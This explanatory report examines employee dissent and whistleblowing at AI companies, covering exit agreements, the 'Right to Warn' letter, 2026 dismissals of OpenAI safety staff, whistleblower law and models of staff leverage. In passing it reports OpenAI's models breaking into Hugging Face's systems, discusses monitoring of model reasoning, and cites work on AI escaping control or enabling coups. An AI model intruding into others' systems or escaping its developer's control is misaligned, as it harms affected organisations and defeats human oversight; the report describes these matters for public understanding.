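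Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement on 17 May 2024. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) quotes her as writing that they barred former employees from criticising the company for life, and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reports that he said he was embarrassed by the provision for doing so and had not known about it.

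Documents leaked to Vox a few days later made this harder to believe. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. Altman may have signed without reading them closely, but senior staff were involved in the arrangement. The leaked exit letter bears the name of Jason Kwon, as general counsel. Kwon soon afterwards apologised for the distress the terms had caused.

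Executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. CNBC (2024), which saw the memo, reported that the company also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms and to remove them from its standard exit papers.

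Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. It did not cover those with mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. These people had probably negotiated their departures, and they may include senior staff who know a lot about the company. Outsiders cannot count them, because someone still under such an agreement may not be free to mention it.

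The release is one of the few results of employee dissent at an AI company that someone other than its managers can enforce. OpenAI gave up its rights in writing, and courts and arbitrators will often hold a company to such a promise, especially if the other side has relied on it. A former employee whose equity OpenAI tried to cancel could cite the memo. Unlike the Google staff who opposed Maven, OpenAI's former employees were parties to the contract in dispute. OpenAI has not publicly gone back on the release in the two and a half years since.

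It gives less protection to employees who leave in the future, because OpenAI could add a new clause to its standard exit papers. It also left the duty of confidentiality in place. The leaked agreement's definition of confidential information includes forecasts, staffing, operational procedures and contract provisions. A former employee can therefore say that OpenAI is careless about safety, but may not be able to publish the test results that would prove it.

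### The "Right to Warn" letter

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, had refused to sign the exit papers even though he expected to lose equity worth most of his family's wealth. On 4 June he and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and all the current ones signed anonymously. The group also accused OpenAI of using "hardball tactics" to keep workers quiet, according to a New York Times report quoted in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

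The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because those laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks they worried about broke no law. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity
- to give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
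- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

No leading AI company appears to have adopted all four. The ban on gag clauses is the most widely adopted. OpenAI had largely met it before the letter appeared. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms in some of its severance agreements, and in its October 2024 safety policy it promised not to use such terms to stop staff from raising safety concerns. Google has started removing a similar clause from new contracts.

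OpenAI and Anthropic also have anonymous reporting channels, but the reports go to people inside the company, whereas the signatories wanted an independent body to receive them too. The promise not to punish people who publish confidential information is the hardest for a company to make, because each employee would decide whether the other channels had failed. The signatories partly accepted this, agreeing that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists.

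### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Wang was a programme manager.

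OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). On 8 October they published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, and each described what OpenAI had told them.

Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, but he said the company told him it no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him which messages were at issue or put anything in writing, and a security guard walked him out.

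Balesni had been working with other AI companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). According to Korbak and colleagues, he had discussed this work with board members and top executives, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

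Wang's case concerned an executive's email. She said she had received access to the inbox for recruiting and later asked the IT department to revoke it, but the department didn't. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

The three also denied leaking information to The Information, a technology news site that had reported on worries about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They had heard a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

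OpenAI replied that the dismissals followed a "breach of trust" and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR. But it told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator, which suggests this work was at least part of the complaint.

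The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. The letter urged OpenAI to keep its models open to monitoring, let its researchers talk freely with outside experts, and embed outside auditors in the company, as Altman had promised in September. The researchers did not ask for their jobs back. In an internal memo, an OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with all three proposals.

They disagree about whether the three broke any rule that existed at the time, and whether that was the real reason for dismissing them. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". That would have made it easy for a careful person to break a rule unknowingly, and for a company that wanted to dismiss someone to find a reason.

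OpenAI has published no evidence for its account, and METR declined to comment. A company can have good reasons not to release details about people it has dismissed, but without them outsiders can't judge what happened. Wang's version would be the easiest to check because her requests to the IT department should have left a record.

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the few employees who had not signed the 2023 letter supporting Altman. By his account, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*, the company objected to a document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback.

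The dismissals may discourage other staff from working with outside auditors even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Its remaining employees know that a colleague whose job was to talk to METR was dismissed, but not which of his messages was the problem. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would also help the company, because it could then point to the one someone had broken.

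Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that by the end of October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives had asked Altman in a letter to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight exists. Such a letter puts political pressure on a company but cannot reinstate dismissed staff.

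### The petition at Google DeepMind

On 3 November The Washington Post reported that Google DeepMind researchers were petitioning managers to release them from contract terms that restrict what they can say about AI risks. The terms include a ban on criticising the company, even after they leave, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, described growing frustration at DeepMind's London offices.

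Google said it did not plan to enforce the ban after people leave, and that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". It has begun removing the ban from new contracts but has not changed old ones. One employee, speaking anonymously, said if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

Google's answer gives staff much less protection than OpenAI gave its former employees in 2024. OpenAI wrote to them and gave up its rights, while Google told a newspaper what it plans to do, and it can change those plans. Google's statement also does not protect current employees. Some former DeepMind staff, including Alex Turner and Andreas Kirsch, have criticised the company publicly since leaving, which fits its claim that it does not enforce the ban. But a researcher deciding whether to speak would have to trust that Google will treat her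 the same way.

British law protects London staff who disclose information if they reasonably believe that it shows a danger to health or safety, a crime or a breach of a legal duty, and that disclosing it is in the public interest. A contract clause is void to the extent that it forbids such a disclosure. But the rules are much stricter for disclosures to the press than for those to an employer or regulator, and a general warning about where AI is heading might not qualify for protection.

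### What the law protects

In California, as in almost every American state, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason or none, unless a law or contract forbids that reason. OpenAI therefore has no general duty to prove its account of the October dismissals. The researchers would have to show that it broke a specific law.

The most relevant law is SB 53, a California law on advanced AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They may not gag or punish a "covered employee" for reporting either a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute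 in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This requirement turns part of the "Right to Warn" principle on anonymous reporting into law.

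SB 53 has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers. It also protects only reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague who can deal with the problem. Korbak and Balesni were probably covered employees, but SB 53 would not protect what they told METR, because METR is a private nonprofit. It could protect warnings they gave their own managers.

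An older provision, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, applies to any job. It protects employees who report suspected breaches of the law to a manager or the government, or who refuse to take part in an illegal act. It does not protect someone who objects to a legal act.

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 is the main American law on collective action by employees. It lets them act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union, but it excludes supervisors, and so many of the senior people a company would least like to lose. The action must also relate to their interests as employees. In 1978 the Supreme Court accepted that this could include some political appeals, but said that the connection to those interests could become too weak for the Act to apply. In 1953 it had allowed a television company to dismiss technicians who handed out leaflets that attacked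 its programmes but did not mention their labour dispute.

A petition about what a customer does with a product could easily fall on the wrong side of that line. Staff would have a stronger case if they asked for something that affected their own work, such as the right to refuse certain assignments. Legal protection also depends on the form of the protest. People who walk out together can keep it, but those who stay at work and refuse only some of their tasks generally lose it. Staff can also lose it by occupying an office, as protesters did at Microsoft and Google.

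Senators and representatives from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect staff and contractors across the country who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to managers, regulators or Congress. Someone who lost their job could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it did not decide within 180 days, sue in federal court. No employment contract could waive these rights. Congress has not passed the bill, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

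The European Union's general whistleblower law, a 2019 directive, has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees and contractors, and makes the employer prove that any harm they suffered was not retaliation. Unlike SB 53, it sometimes protects people who go to the press, for instance if the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public faces an imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

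### Two engineers compared

Suppose a California company sells the US military a model that analyses drone images, under a lawful contract. Maya, a software engineer there, signs a petition against the contract, tells a reporter that it is immoral and declines to work on it. Her colleague Paul tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. He finds that a new model gives detailed help with making a pathogen and that his managers left this out of the safety report they published, so he tells the state attorney general.

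| Law | Maya, who objects to the contract | Paul, who reports the danger |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government | Yes. His job is covered, and the misleading report may itself break SB 53 |
| California Labor Code | No. She does not claim that anyone broke the law | Yes, if he reasonably believes the omission was illegal |
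| National Labor Relations Act | Perhaps for the petition, if it concerns working conditions; probably not for declining the work | Probably not, because he acted alone |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Probably not | Yes, if Congress passes it |
| EU rules, if they worked in the EU | No. The AI Act exempts purely military systems | Yes, if the omission breached the AI Act and he told an EU authority |

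Paul would lose most of his protection under American law if he took the results to a newspaper instead of the attorney general. If his job were designing the company's website and he had found the results by chance, SB 53 would not cover him, though the Labor Code still might.

Most of the staff who protested over Maven, HoloLens and the classified contracts were in Maya's position. They mainly objected to work their companies had openly agreed to do, whereas whistleblower laws protect people who reveal wrongdoing or danger. Governments have some reason to limit protection in this way. If every employee had a legal right to refuse lawful tasks and keep their job, employers could find it difficult to assign work at all. A narrower right, such as a right to refuse work on weapons, would be easier to defend and is close to what DeepMind's union organisers want.

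Maya's legal position would improve if she discovered that the military was breaking the law. A federal statute protects defence contractors' employees who report contract-related illegal conduct to an inspector general, a member of Congress or a responsible manager. It has an exception for work for the intelligence agencies. But she would need evidence, which is hard to get when the customer's work is classified.

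## What gave staff leverage, and what took it away

The disputes compare as follows on the five questions about demands, leverage, results, enforcement and duration.

| Case | What staff demanded | What they could withhold | What changed | Who can enforce it | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven (2018) | Cancel the contract; never build warfare technology | Scarce AI skills; work on the air gap | Google let the contract lapse and published its AI Principles | Only Google | About three years for military cloud bids; under seven for the weapons pledge |
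| Google, Dragonfly (2018) | Drop the search engine; tell staff what they are building | Approval in a required privacy review | Google stopped the work | Only Google | No known revival |
| Microsoft, HoloLens (2019) | Cancel the Army contract; end weapons work; create an outside ethics board | Very little, since about 0.2% of staff signed | Nothing | – | – |
| OpenAI, Sam Altman (2023) | Reinstate Altman; replace the board | Almost all the company's labour | Altman returned under a mostly new board | Nobody | Three years |
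| OpenAI, exit agreements (2024) | Stop using earned shares to silence leavers | Their signatures on the exit papers | OpenAI released most former staff from the gag terms | The former staff | Two and a half years |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200 (2025) | End all work for the Israeli military | Little labour; possibly inside information | Microsoft disabled some services to one unit | Only Microsoft | Over a year |
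| OpenAI, Pentagon contract (2026) | Firmer limits on surveillance and weapons | Their continued presence, though few threatened to leave | OpenAI announced new surveillance clauses | Only OpenAI | Nine months, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Google, classified contract (2026) | Red lines on weapons and surveillance; later, no classified work | Possibly one executive whom Google badly wanted to keep | Nothing binding | – | – |
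| OpenAI, Greg Brockman's donation (2026) | Distance the company from the super PAC | Researchers who might join Anthropic | Brockman withheld $25 million | Nobody | At least four months |

Staff got at least part of what they wanted in seven of these nine disputes. That proportion is a poor guide to how often staff succeed, since many disputes never become public. The cases are more useful for testing whether staff need a particular source of leverage to win, and whether having it is enough.

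### Scarce skills and somewhere to go

All nine disputes took place at companies that compete for skilled technical staff, so scarce skills alone can't explain why only some objections worked. Jeff Dean was probably harder to replace than anyone who signed the Maven letter, and Google still accepted the Pentagon's terms. Scarce skills give staff leverage only if managers believe those staff will leave, and there is no public evidence that Dean threatened to.

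A threat to quit is more believable when staff have another job to go to. Microsoft offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff in 2023, and no other group in the table had a comparable offer. But a collective job offer isn't necessary, since the Maven protesters and OpenAI's former employees won concessions without one.

People who object to military work now have fewer places to work. By May 2026 most of the large AI companies had accepted similar Pentagon terms, so a Google engineer who resigned over the contract would have found much the same at OpenAI or Microsoft. Anthropic was the obvious alternative, which may have made each departure more worrying for managers because it would strengthen a direct competitor.

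### Work that managers cannot do without

Jane McAlevey, a labour organiser who studied union campaigns, described a pork factory where the workers who unloaded pigs could stop the production line and cause a traffic jam on the motorway outside. Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, compare these workers with the nine Google engineers who refused to build the air gap. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because Google could have found other engineers. Dragonfly's privacy reviewers were in a stronger position because a company rule required their approval, but executives had bypassed that rule a year earlier.

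General-purpose models give staff fewer chances of this kind. Once the Pentagon has broad rights to a finished model, it can find new uses for the model without involving the company's engineers or reviewers.

### Timing and the size of the demand

The record doesn't support a general rule that staff should object before their company signs a contract. Turner started two months before Google's deal and failed, while the concessions over Maven, Unit 8200 and OpenAI's Pentagon contract all came after the contracts were signed. Signing does limit what a company can concede, though. Google waited for its contract to expire, Microsoft relied on a breach of its terms, and OpenAI needed the Pentagon's agreement.

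The clearest success for early action began in December 2016, when 2,843 technology workers pledged not to help build a database of Muslims in the United States, an idea Donald Trump had talked about. Until then, Twitter had been the only large technology company to oppose it publicly. Facebook, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others afterwards made similar commitments, and the administration did not pursue the policy. Boag and colleagues count this as a victory for the workers. It may have been one, but the companies had no contract to lose, because nobody had offered them the work.

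Narrow demands do better on the whole, though some fail. OpenAI's former employees wanted the company to drop particular clauses, and Dragonfly's privacy team objected to one use of data. In 2019, Microsoft staff asked the company to end all weapons work and got nothing. That same year, hundreds of employees at GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, asked GitHub to cancel a single contract with US immigration enforcement. GitHub kept the contract, even though more than 700 outside developers backed the employees.

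A broad demand may also help staff win a narrow concession. Campaigners at Microsoft wanted the company to cut all ties with the Israeli military, which made switching off services to one unit look moderate. Abdalla argues that technology workers need a "radical flank", a group whose more extreme aims and methods make other protesters seem reasonable. He describes the research on radical flanks as mixed, and a group that goes too far can discredit everyone on its side.

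### Outside pressure and the cost of giving way

In nearly every success, outsiders were pushing for the same thing as staff. Journalists did so over Unit 8200 and the exit agreements, customers and lawyers over OpenAI's Pentagon deal, and Microsoft and investors over Altman. This condition has the fewest exceptions, although successes that stayed private might not fit it.

Facial recognition shows more clearly how the two kinds of pressure can combine. In June 2018, 500 Amazon employees signed a letter asking the company to stop selling its software to police forces. Amazon kept selling it for two years despite the letter. After police murdered George Floyd and millions of people joined protests, Amazon suspended police use for a year in June 2020, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Researchers, civil rights groups and employees had spent years arguing for a ban, so when Amazon needed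 to make a concession, one had already been proposed.

Most of the concessions also required the companies to give up little. Maven was worth a tiny share of Google's revenue, Brockman kept his own money, and OpenAI gave up a power over former employees' shares that it said it had never used. Boag and colleagues quote McAlevey's rule that "High concession costs require high power." The cases in the table fit this rule well. A few per cent of staff could win a concession when the company had little to lose, but removing most of OpenAI's board took 97% of its employees.

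Conceding to staff can set a precedent as well as lose the company revenue. Cancelling the headset contract would have suggested that staff could veto a customer, whereas enforcing an existing ban in 2025 set no such precedent.

### Competitors and governments

When a competitor is willing to take the work, refusing it becomes more expensive for a company and less useful to the people its staff want to protect. The second effect is easier to see in the cases. Microsoft acted even though Unit 8200's recordings could be moved to Amazon, but that option may have made the concession almost worthless.

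Staff gain leverage when AI companies compete to hire them, since an engineer with offers from three laboratories is in a better position than one with none. Competition among the same companies for a contract can weaken that leverage.

Government retaliation is the biggest change since 2018. Google annoyed the Pentagon by leaving Maven, but it faced nothing like Anthropic's supply-chain risk designation. After February 2026, managers at other companies had to consider what the government might do to them if they sided with their staff. The risk of retaliation probably weakened Google's objectors more than any shortage of signatures did, although Google may have wanted the contract anyway.

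*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) argues that states often have reason to rely on powerful technology companies instead of restraining them, because these companies add to national power. OpenAI benefited from this in March 2026, just after the Pentagon cut off Anthropic.

### Belfield's analysis and how it has aged

Belfield tried in early 2020 to explain why AI workers had recently been so successful. He measured bargaining power by how much each side can hurt the other by refusing to agree, and how well it can bear its own losses. Following the legal scholars Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, he looked at five factors:

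- **The product.** Online services need constant maintenance, so a company can't build up stock to see it through a strike. Companies that sell to the public, such as Google, also have more to fear from bad publicity than those with a few large clients.
- **The structure of bargaining.** This favoured employers, because few technology workers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.
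- **The method of production.** AI companies depended on highly skilled people and could not keep going with a skeleton staff.
- **The economy.** Demand for AI specialists exceeded supply, though estimates of the worldwide supply ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000.
- **Commitment to acting together.** AI researchers went to the same conferences, shared many values and seemed willing to resign.

He also treated AI researchers as an expert community, a network of specialists who share beliefs about their field and want similar policies. Such groups tend to be most persuasive when an issue is new, they can reach decision-makers, and their members agree. They can have influence even when they have no employer to threaten. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because of its work with an arms manufacturer. KAIST soon said it would not develop autonomous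 weapons.

Finally, Belfield suggested that staff could be veto players, meaning people whose agreement is necessary for any change. The Pentagon and company managers had apparently thought that military AI needed only their own agreement, then discovered that employees could block it. This describes 2018 better than 2026, because employees never had a formal veto, and Google and OpenAI both signed classified contracts despite their objections.

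Several of Belfield's forecasts have held up. He expected the bargaining structure to keep favouring employers, and it largely has, although some companies have relaxed their gag clauses. He thought experts would lose influence as the issue became less new and more political, and that supporters of military work might prove more united than its opponents. Both predictions fit what happened over the Pentagon contracts. He also saw that Silicon Valley and the Pentagon might come to terms.

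He was mainly unsure whether the supply of AI talent would catch up with demand. The answer has differed by occupation. JS Tan, a former Microsoft engineer who has studied employee activism with the Columbia University researcher Emily Mazo, said that AI researchers had displaced app and web developers among the most sought-after technology workers. The New York Times' *Despite Crackdown on Activism, Tech Employees Are Still Picking Fights* reported that many other developers feared their careers were in decline.

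Boag and colleagues criticise Belfield for relying on a few famous campaigns and on industry-wide conditions. Such conditions can explain why 2018 was a good year for protest, but not why Google's employees succeeded over Maven when Microsoft's failed over HoloLens a few months later. Belfield also says little about the possibility that a government would punish a company for refusing.

### What researchers have counted

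Boag and colleagues coded 150 protests over ethical issues from an archive kept by Collective Action in Tech, which documents organising by technology workers. Letters and petitions made up 73 of them. Only 11 were strikes, and the archive contained no strike by a majority of a company's workforce. They write that campaigns in 2017 and 2018 sometimes won with the public support of 1 to 3% of employees. Companies then learned that they could wait out a few days of bad press until an open letter was forgotten.

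That explanation is plausible, but the archive can't prove it, because it lists individual actions and doesn't consistently record how campaigns ended. Some companies do seem to have hardened their attitude. Microsoft sold its stake in an Israeli facial recognition start-up in 2020 after protests by employees and activists, according to the Daily Herald's *Big Tech takes a harder line against worker activism, political dissent*. Five years later, it fired the two women who disrupted its anniversary event.

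Most workplace protest is unrelated to customers. Abdalla found newspaper reports of 153 actions at Google and Microsoft, of which 28% concerned pay, benefits or employment status and 14% opposed war or supported Palestinians. Only about 40% of the 153 also appear in the Collective Action in Tech archive, so both sources are probably missing many actions.

Abdalla also asked activists from the two companies to compare 37 kinds of action. They generally thought riskier actions had more impact, with a correlation of 0.58. They rated strikes and disruptive protests high on both risk and impact, but placed resignations in the lower half for impact despite the risk. Only five people completed the whole exercise, and it measured their opinions rather than actual results.

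In *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026), Mazo divides recent organising into periods. From about 2014 to 2019, workers mostly protested about outside issues such as immigration policy and government contracts. Many were ignored or punished, and concluded that they and their managers wanted different things. From 2019 to 2022, they focused more on unions, pay transparency and getting dismissed colleagues reinstated.

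Two disputes from 2026 show that staff have more leverage while they still have something to withhold. More than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against a programme that recorded their computer use to train AI models, and the company agreed to let them pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time. At Oracle, over 600 people who had already lost their jobs asked for better severance. The company said it would only accept individual letters, but nothing happened after they sent them.

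### A bargain in numbers

Suppose a government offers an AI company a contract worth $500 million, and ten key employees object and threaten to leave if the company signs. Each has a 30% chance of leaving, and each departure would cost the company $200 million. The expected cost of signing is 10 × 0.3 × $200 million, or $600 million, which is more than the contract is worth, so managers might refuse it.

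Management then offers each of the ten a retention bonus of $15 million, and the probability that each will leave falls to 0.1. The bonuses cost $150 million, and the expected loss from departures drops to $200 million. Signing now costs $350 million, so the company signs.

Each $15 million bonus reduces the company's expected loss by $40 million. The company doesn't need to pay all ten, because with five bonuses signing would cost $475 million, which is less than the contract is worth.

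If staff had been harder to tempt and the bonuses had only cut the probability to 0.2, signing would have cost $550 million and the company would still have refused. Managers have to make staying attractive enough, but they don't have to persuade anyone that the contract is right.

The threat of government retaliation makes refusing more expensive for the company. Suppose that refusing would bring penalties with an expected cost of $400 million. Counting the lost contract, the company would lose $900 million by refusing, so the staff's original threat, worth $600 million, would no longer work even if nobody accepted a bonus.

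### One person or thousands

The example assumes that each of the ten decides alone, but Turner objected to coalitions on the grounds that people's decisions affect one another. If management pays only the three most senior objectors, the other seven might lose heart when they hear about it. If everyone's probability of leaving then falls to 0.1, signing costs just $245 million, with $45 million in bonuses and $200 million in expected losses from departures.

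This is the reasoning behind his coalition of one. Suppose one person is worth $1 billion to the company and has a 0.6 probability of leaving. The expected cost is again $600 million, but this person has no allies for management to win over. Someone who is already very rich may also care little about a bonus.

However, the whole plan fails if that person stays. In the example, the chance of that is 40%, but if ten people decide independently, the chance that all of them stay is about 3%. A chief executive can also talk to one person privately and may learn whether the threat is real.

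The strongest argument that numbers give staff leverage is that departures do more damage when they happen together. A team of twelve can usually cover for one missing colleague, but if ten leave, there may be nobody left who understands the system. Adding up the damage from each departure separately therefore underestimates the threat from a large group. In 2023, OpenAI's directors faced the loss of the company itself, and no retention bonus they could have offered would have prevented it.

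Members of a large group still don't know who will keep their word, which is the problem that worried Turner. McAlevey's solution was to test support with small, visible actions before making a serious threat. Organisers might ask everyone to sign a majority petition or wear a red shirt on a particular day, and see which departments didn't take part. These tests take months, but staff at OpenAI and Google had only days or weeks to respond to the Pentagon deals.

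Collective action also suits people who can't afford to resign. A strike lets them withhold work and keep their jobs, and American labour law gives more protection to people who act together than to a lone objector. Most employees have to rely on numbers anyway, because they aren't valuable enough to a company to have much influence alone.

### Layoffs

The job market has worsened for many technology workers. Between 2023 and 2025, postings for software developers and other key technical roles fell more than twice as fast as those for other office jobs, according to data from the analytics firm Revelio Labs cited by the Daily Herald. Bansal reports that technology companies laid off close to 400,000 people between the start of 2025 and June 2026.

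An engineer who expects to spend a year looking for work can't threaten to leave as convincingly as one with several offers. Fear may also stop people from speaking at all. The Daily Herald, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Google's internal message boards were remarkably quiet when the company dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. But Google had restricted those boards and fired protesters the year before, so the silence can't be attributed to layoffs alone.

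Job insecurity has also pushed some people to organise. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 44 organisers in the American technology industry, link the growth of unionisation efforts to increasingly precarious work. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and member of the Alphabet Workers Union, said conversations about organising had doubled in a year. This fits Hirschman's idea that people speak up when it is hard to leave, though the difficulty of leaving also gives their objections less force.

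The new organisers often have different priorities. Freedman told Bansal that his union was focusing on job security and would make "more powerful demands" once it had an understanding with the company. In 2025 more than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for better severance. Workers trying to keep their jobs may join a union sooner, but objections to a military customer might have to wait.

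### Automation and the need for staff

AI researchers have so far escaped much of this pressure, as Google's efforts to keep Dean suggest. But the laboratories are now trying to automate these researchers' work, and AI already does a growing share of it.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues more generally that leaders are restrained by their need for human cooperation. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. AI that outperforms top human experts at such work would remove that restraint. The paper focuses mainly on the risk that a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI project could seize power, but the argument also applies to a chief executive who wants to sign a contract that staff oppose.

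Suppose that in the invented example AI takes over half of each of the ten employees' work, so that losing one costs $100 million instead of $200 million. The expected cost of signing falls to $300 million, and the company signs without paying bonuses. A laboratory that could continue its research with a tenth of its staff would have much less reason to fear a letter like the one OpenAI's directors received in 2023.

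Partial automation may first strengthen a few senior researchers while weakening everyone else. If AI replaces five of the ten and the other five direct large teams of AI agents, each of those researchers might be worth $400 million. Their threat would still be worth $600 million, but half as many people would control it. That would favour Turner's strategy over a mass petition. The continuing competition for researchers suggests that the industry is still at this stage.

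AI systems can also refuse tasks, but their refusals don't give staff leverage. A company can retrain a model that declines to process surveillance data, whereas an engineer who refuses can explain why to her colleagues, and some may join her.

Staff who expect their leverage to shrink have a reason to use it now to win rules that will outlast it. Mazo suggests laws requiring technology companies to give board seats to elected worker representatives, much as German law does for large companies. These directors would keep their votes even if the company needed its workers less. But worker representatives on German supervisory boards can be outvoted, and a company that automated most of its jobs would have few workers left to elect anyone.

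## Does a failed stand make later commitments worth less?

When Google signed its classified contract with the Pentagon, several of its most senior AI researchers had been publicly committed since 2018 to having nothing to do with autonomous weapons. Some were still at the company when Alex Turner published his reasons for leaving. Turner argues in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that by staying they did damage beyond that one contract. His argument has three premises:

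1. A pledge influences other people only to the extent that they believe the signer will keep it.
2. When a company crosses a signer's red line and the signer stays, other people learn that the signer won't act even there.
3. They therefore give less weight to the signer's next commitment, and eventually none.

If he is right, people who expect to lose still have a reason to fight, and people who aren't prepared to act are better off not signing.

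The first premise is nearly true by definition if the pledge is meant as a threat. But a pledge can still be useful after people stop believing the signer, because others can cite it as a standard. In his essay, Turner quotes the 2018 pledge against the people who signed it, which he could not have done if they had only held the same views privately.

### Losing a fight and failing to act

Turner's argument concerns people who said they would act and then didn't. It doesn't apply to everyone who loses a dispute.

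In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work, but he went ahead with the contract. They hadn't promised to do anything if he turned them down, so they broke no promise by staying at the company. An observer would learn that they disliked the contract and that management could ignore them, which is bad for their influence but is little evidence about their honesty.

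Turner resigned without another job, and René Mayrhofer gave up a director's post. The contract stayed in place after both men left, but nobody could reasonably conclude that either would fail to act the next time one of his red lines was crossed.

Someone who complains and stays may also leave later. Nolan reported that Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, publicly described the contract's restrictions as "meaningless weasel words". Kirsch then stayed for about six months. Until he left in October, an outsider might have assumed he would only ever complain.

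### A worked example

Suppose an observer, such as a chief executive or a customer, wants to know whether a company's staff are firm, meaning that they usually act when the company crosses a red line the staff have announced. The observer starts with a probability of 0.5 that they are firm. When a line is crossed, firm staff act with probability 0.9. Other staff act with probability 0.2, because they are sometimes angry enough or have another job to go to.

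Imagine 200 companies, 100 of which have firm staff, and suppose all 200 cross a red line. Firm staff do nothing at 10 companies, and the other staff do nothing at 80. So only 10 of the 90 companies with no action have firm staff. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

P(firm | no action) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11

Staff act at 110 companies and are firm at 90 of them, so a stand that requires sacrifice raises the observer's estimate of the probability that staff are firm to about 0.82. The estimate rises whether or not staff win, because the observer is trying to learn what they are willing to do.

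Suppose the fight looked so hopeless that even firm staff would act only 40% of the time. Firm staff then do nothing at 60 companies and the others at 80, so the estimate falls only to 60/140, or about 0.43. An observer who knows the fight was hopeless therefore shouldn't conclude much from staff doing nothing.

The value of the next pledge depends on how likely staff are to keep it. If the next fight looks winnable, the observer's estimates are:

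| What the observer has seen | Chance that staff are firm | Chance that they act next time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| No action at a red line | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| A costly stand, won or lost | 0.82 | 0.77 |
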